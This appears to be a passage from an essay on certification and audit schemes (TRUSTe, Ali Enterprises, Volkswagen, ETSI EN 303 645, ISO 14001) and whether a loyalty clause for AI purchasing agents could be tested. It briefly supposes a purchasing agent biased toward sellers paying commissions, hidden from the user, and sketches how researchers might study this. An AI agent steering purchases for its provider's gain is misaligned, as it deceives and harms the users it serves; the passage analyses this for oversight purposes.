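Researchers could study behaviour by switching commissions between sellers and testing the same agents before and after their providers were certified, alongside agents from providers that never sought a certificate. Running 1,000 purchases with each agent would be cheap, but finding enough providers would be harder. Comparing five certified companies with five others would provide little evidence, however many purchases each agent made, because one badly run company could change the result.

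### What separates the helpful cases from the misleading ones

| Case | What people wanted | What somebody checked | How the gap came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Websites that would not abuse visitors | Privacy policies and practices, mostly from the sites' own accounts | Automated tests by an outside company |
| Ali Enterprises | A factory that workers could escape from | Documents, and the premises during visits | A fatal fire |
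| Volkswagen | Clean exhaust on the road | Exhaust in a laboratory | Independent analysis |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Devices that are hard to hack | Each provision, after August 2021 | ETSI wrote the missing tests itself |
| ISO 14001 | Less pollution | The management system | Comparison with public emissions data |

In these cases, whether a requirement could be tested did not determine whether it helped or misled. Volkswagen's cars passed a precise test, and an inspector could have tested the exits in Karachi in a minute. The ban on defeat devices had no complete test, but regulators could enforce it once somebody had evidence of a breach.

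It mattered more whether an outsider could discover that a product was not as promised. Investigators could examine the cars, and SiteAdvisor could count a website's emails without asking permission. In Karachi, the workers knew about the danger, but the buyer relied on auditors. Bias in a purchasing agent would be closer to the Karachi case, since the provider holds the commission records and the user sees only the washing machine the agent chose.

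The cases also differ in how closely the public claim matched what was checked. The word "trust" implied far more than TRUSTe's rules covered. When a British manufacturer states an update period, buyers can compare it with the updates they later receive. ISO avoided the problem with ISO 26000 by ruling out certificates. A narrow claim can still leave out what users most need, as happened with clear language in the web accessibility guidelines, but it is less likely to persuade them that the need has been met.

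A clause is also more likely to change a provider's conduct if the provider expects to lose more from a breach than it gains, and if the people looking for breaches do not depend on the provider for their income. Volkswagen eventually paid billions, but only after years of sales. TRUSTe earned fees from the sites it certified and would have lost income by rejecting them.

ETSI's members also broadly agreed on what a secure password was before they wrote the test, an advantage that good incentives alone cannot supply. A committee can publish a loyalty clause first and hope that a test will follow, but researchers would still have to settle whose interest counts and how to tell whether a purchase serves it.
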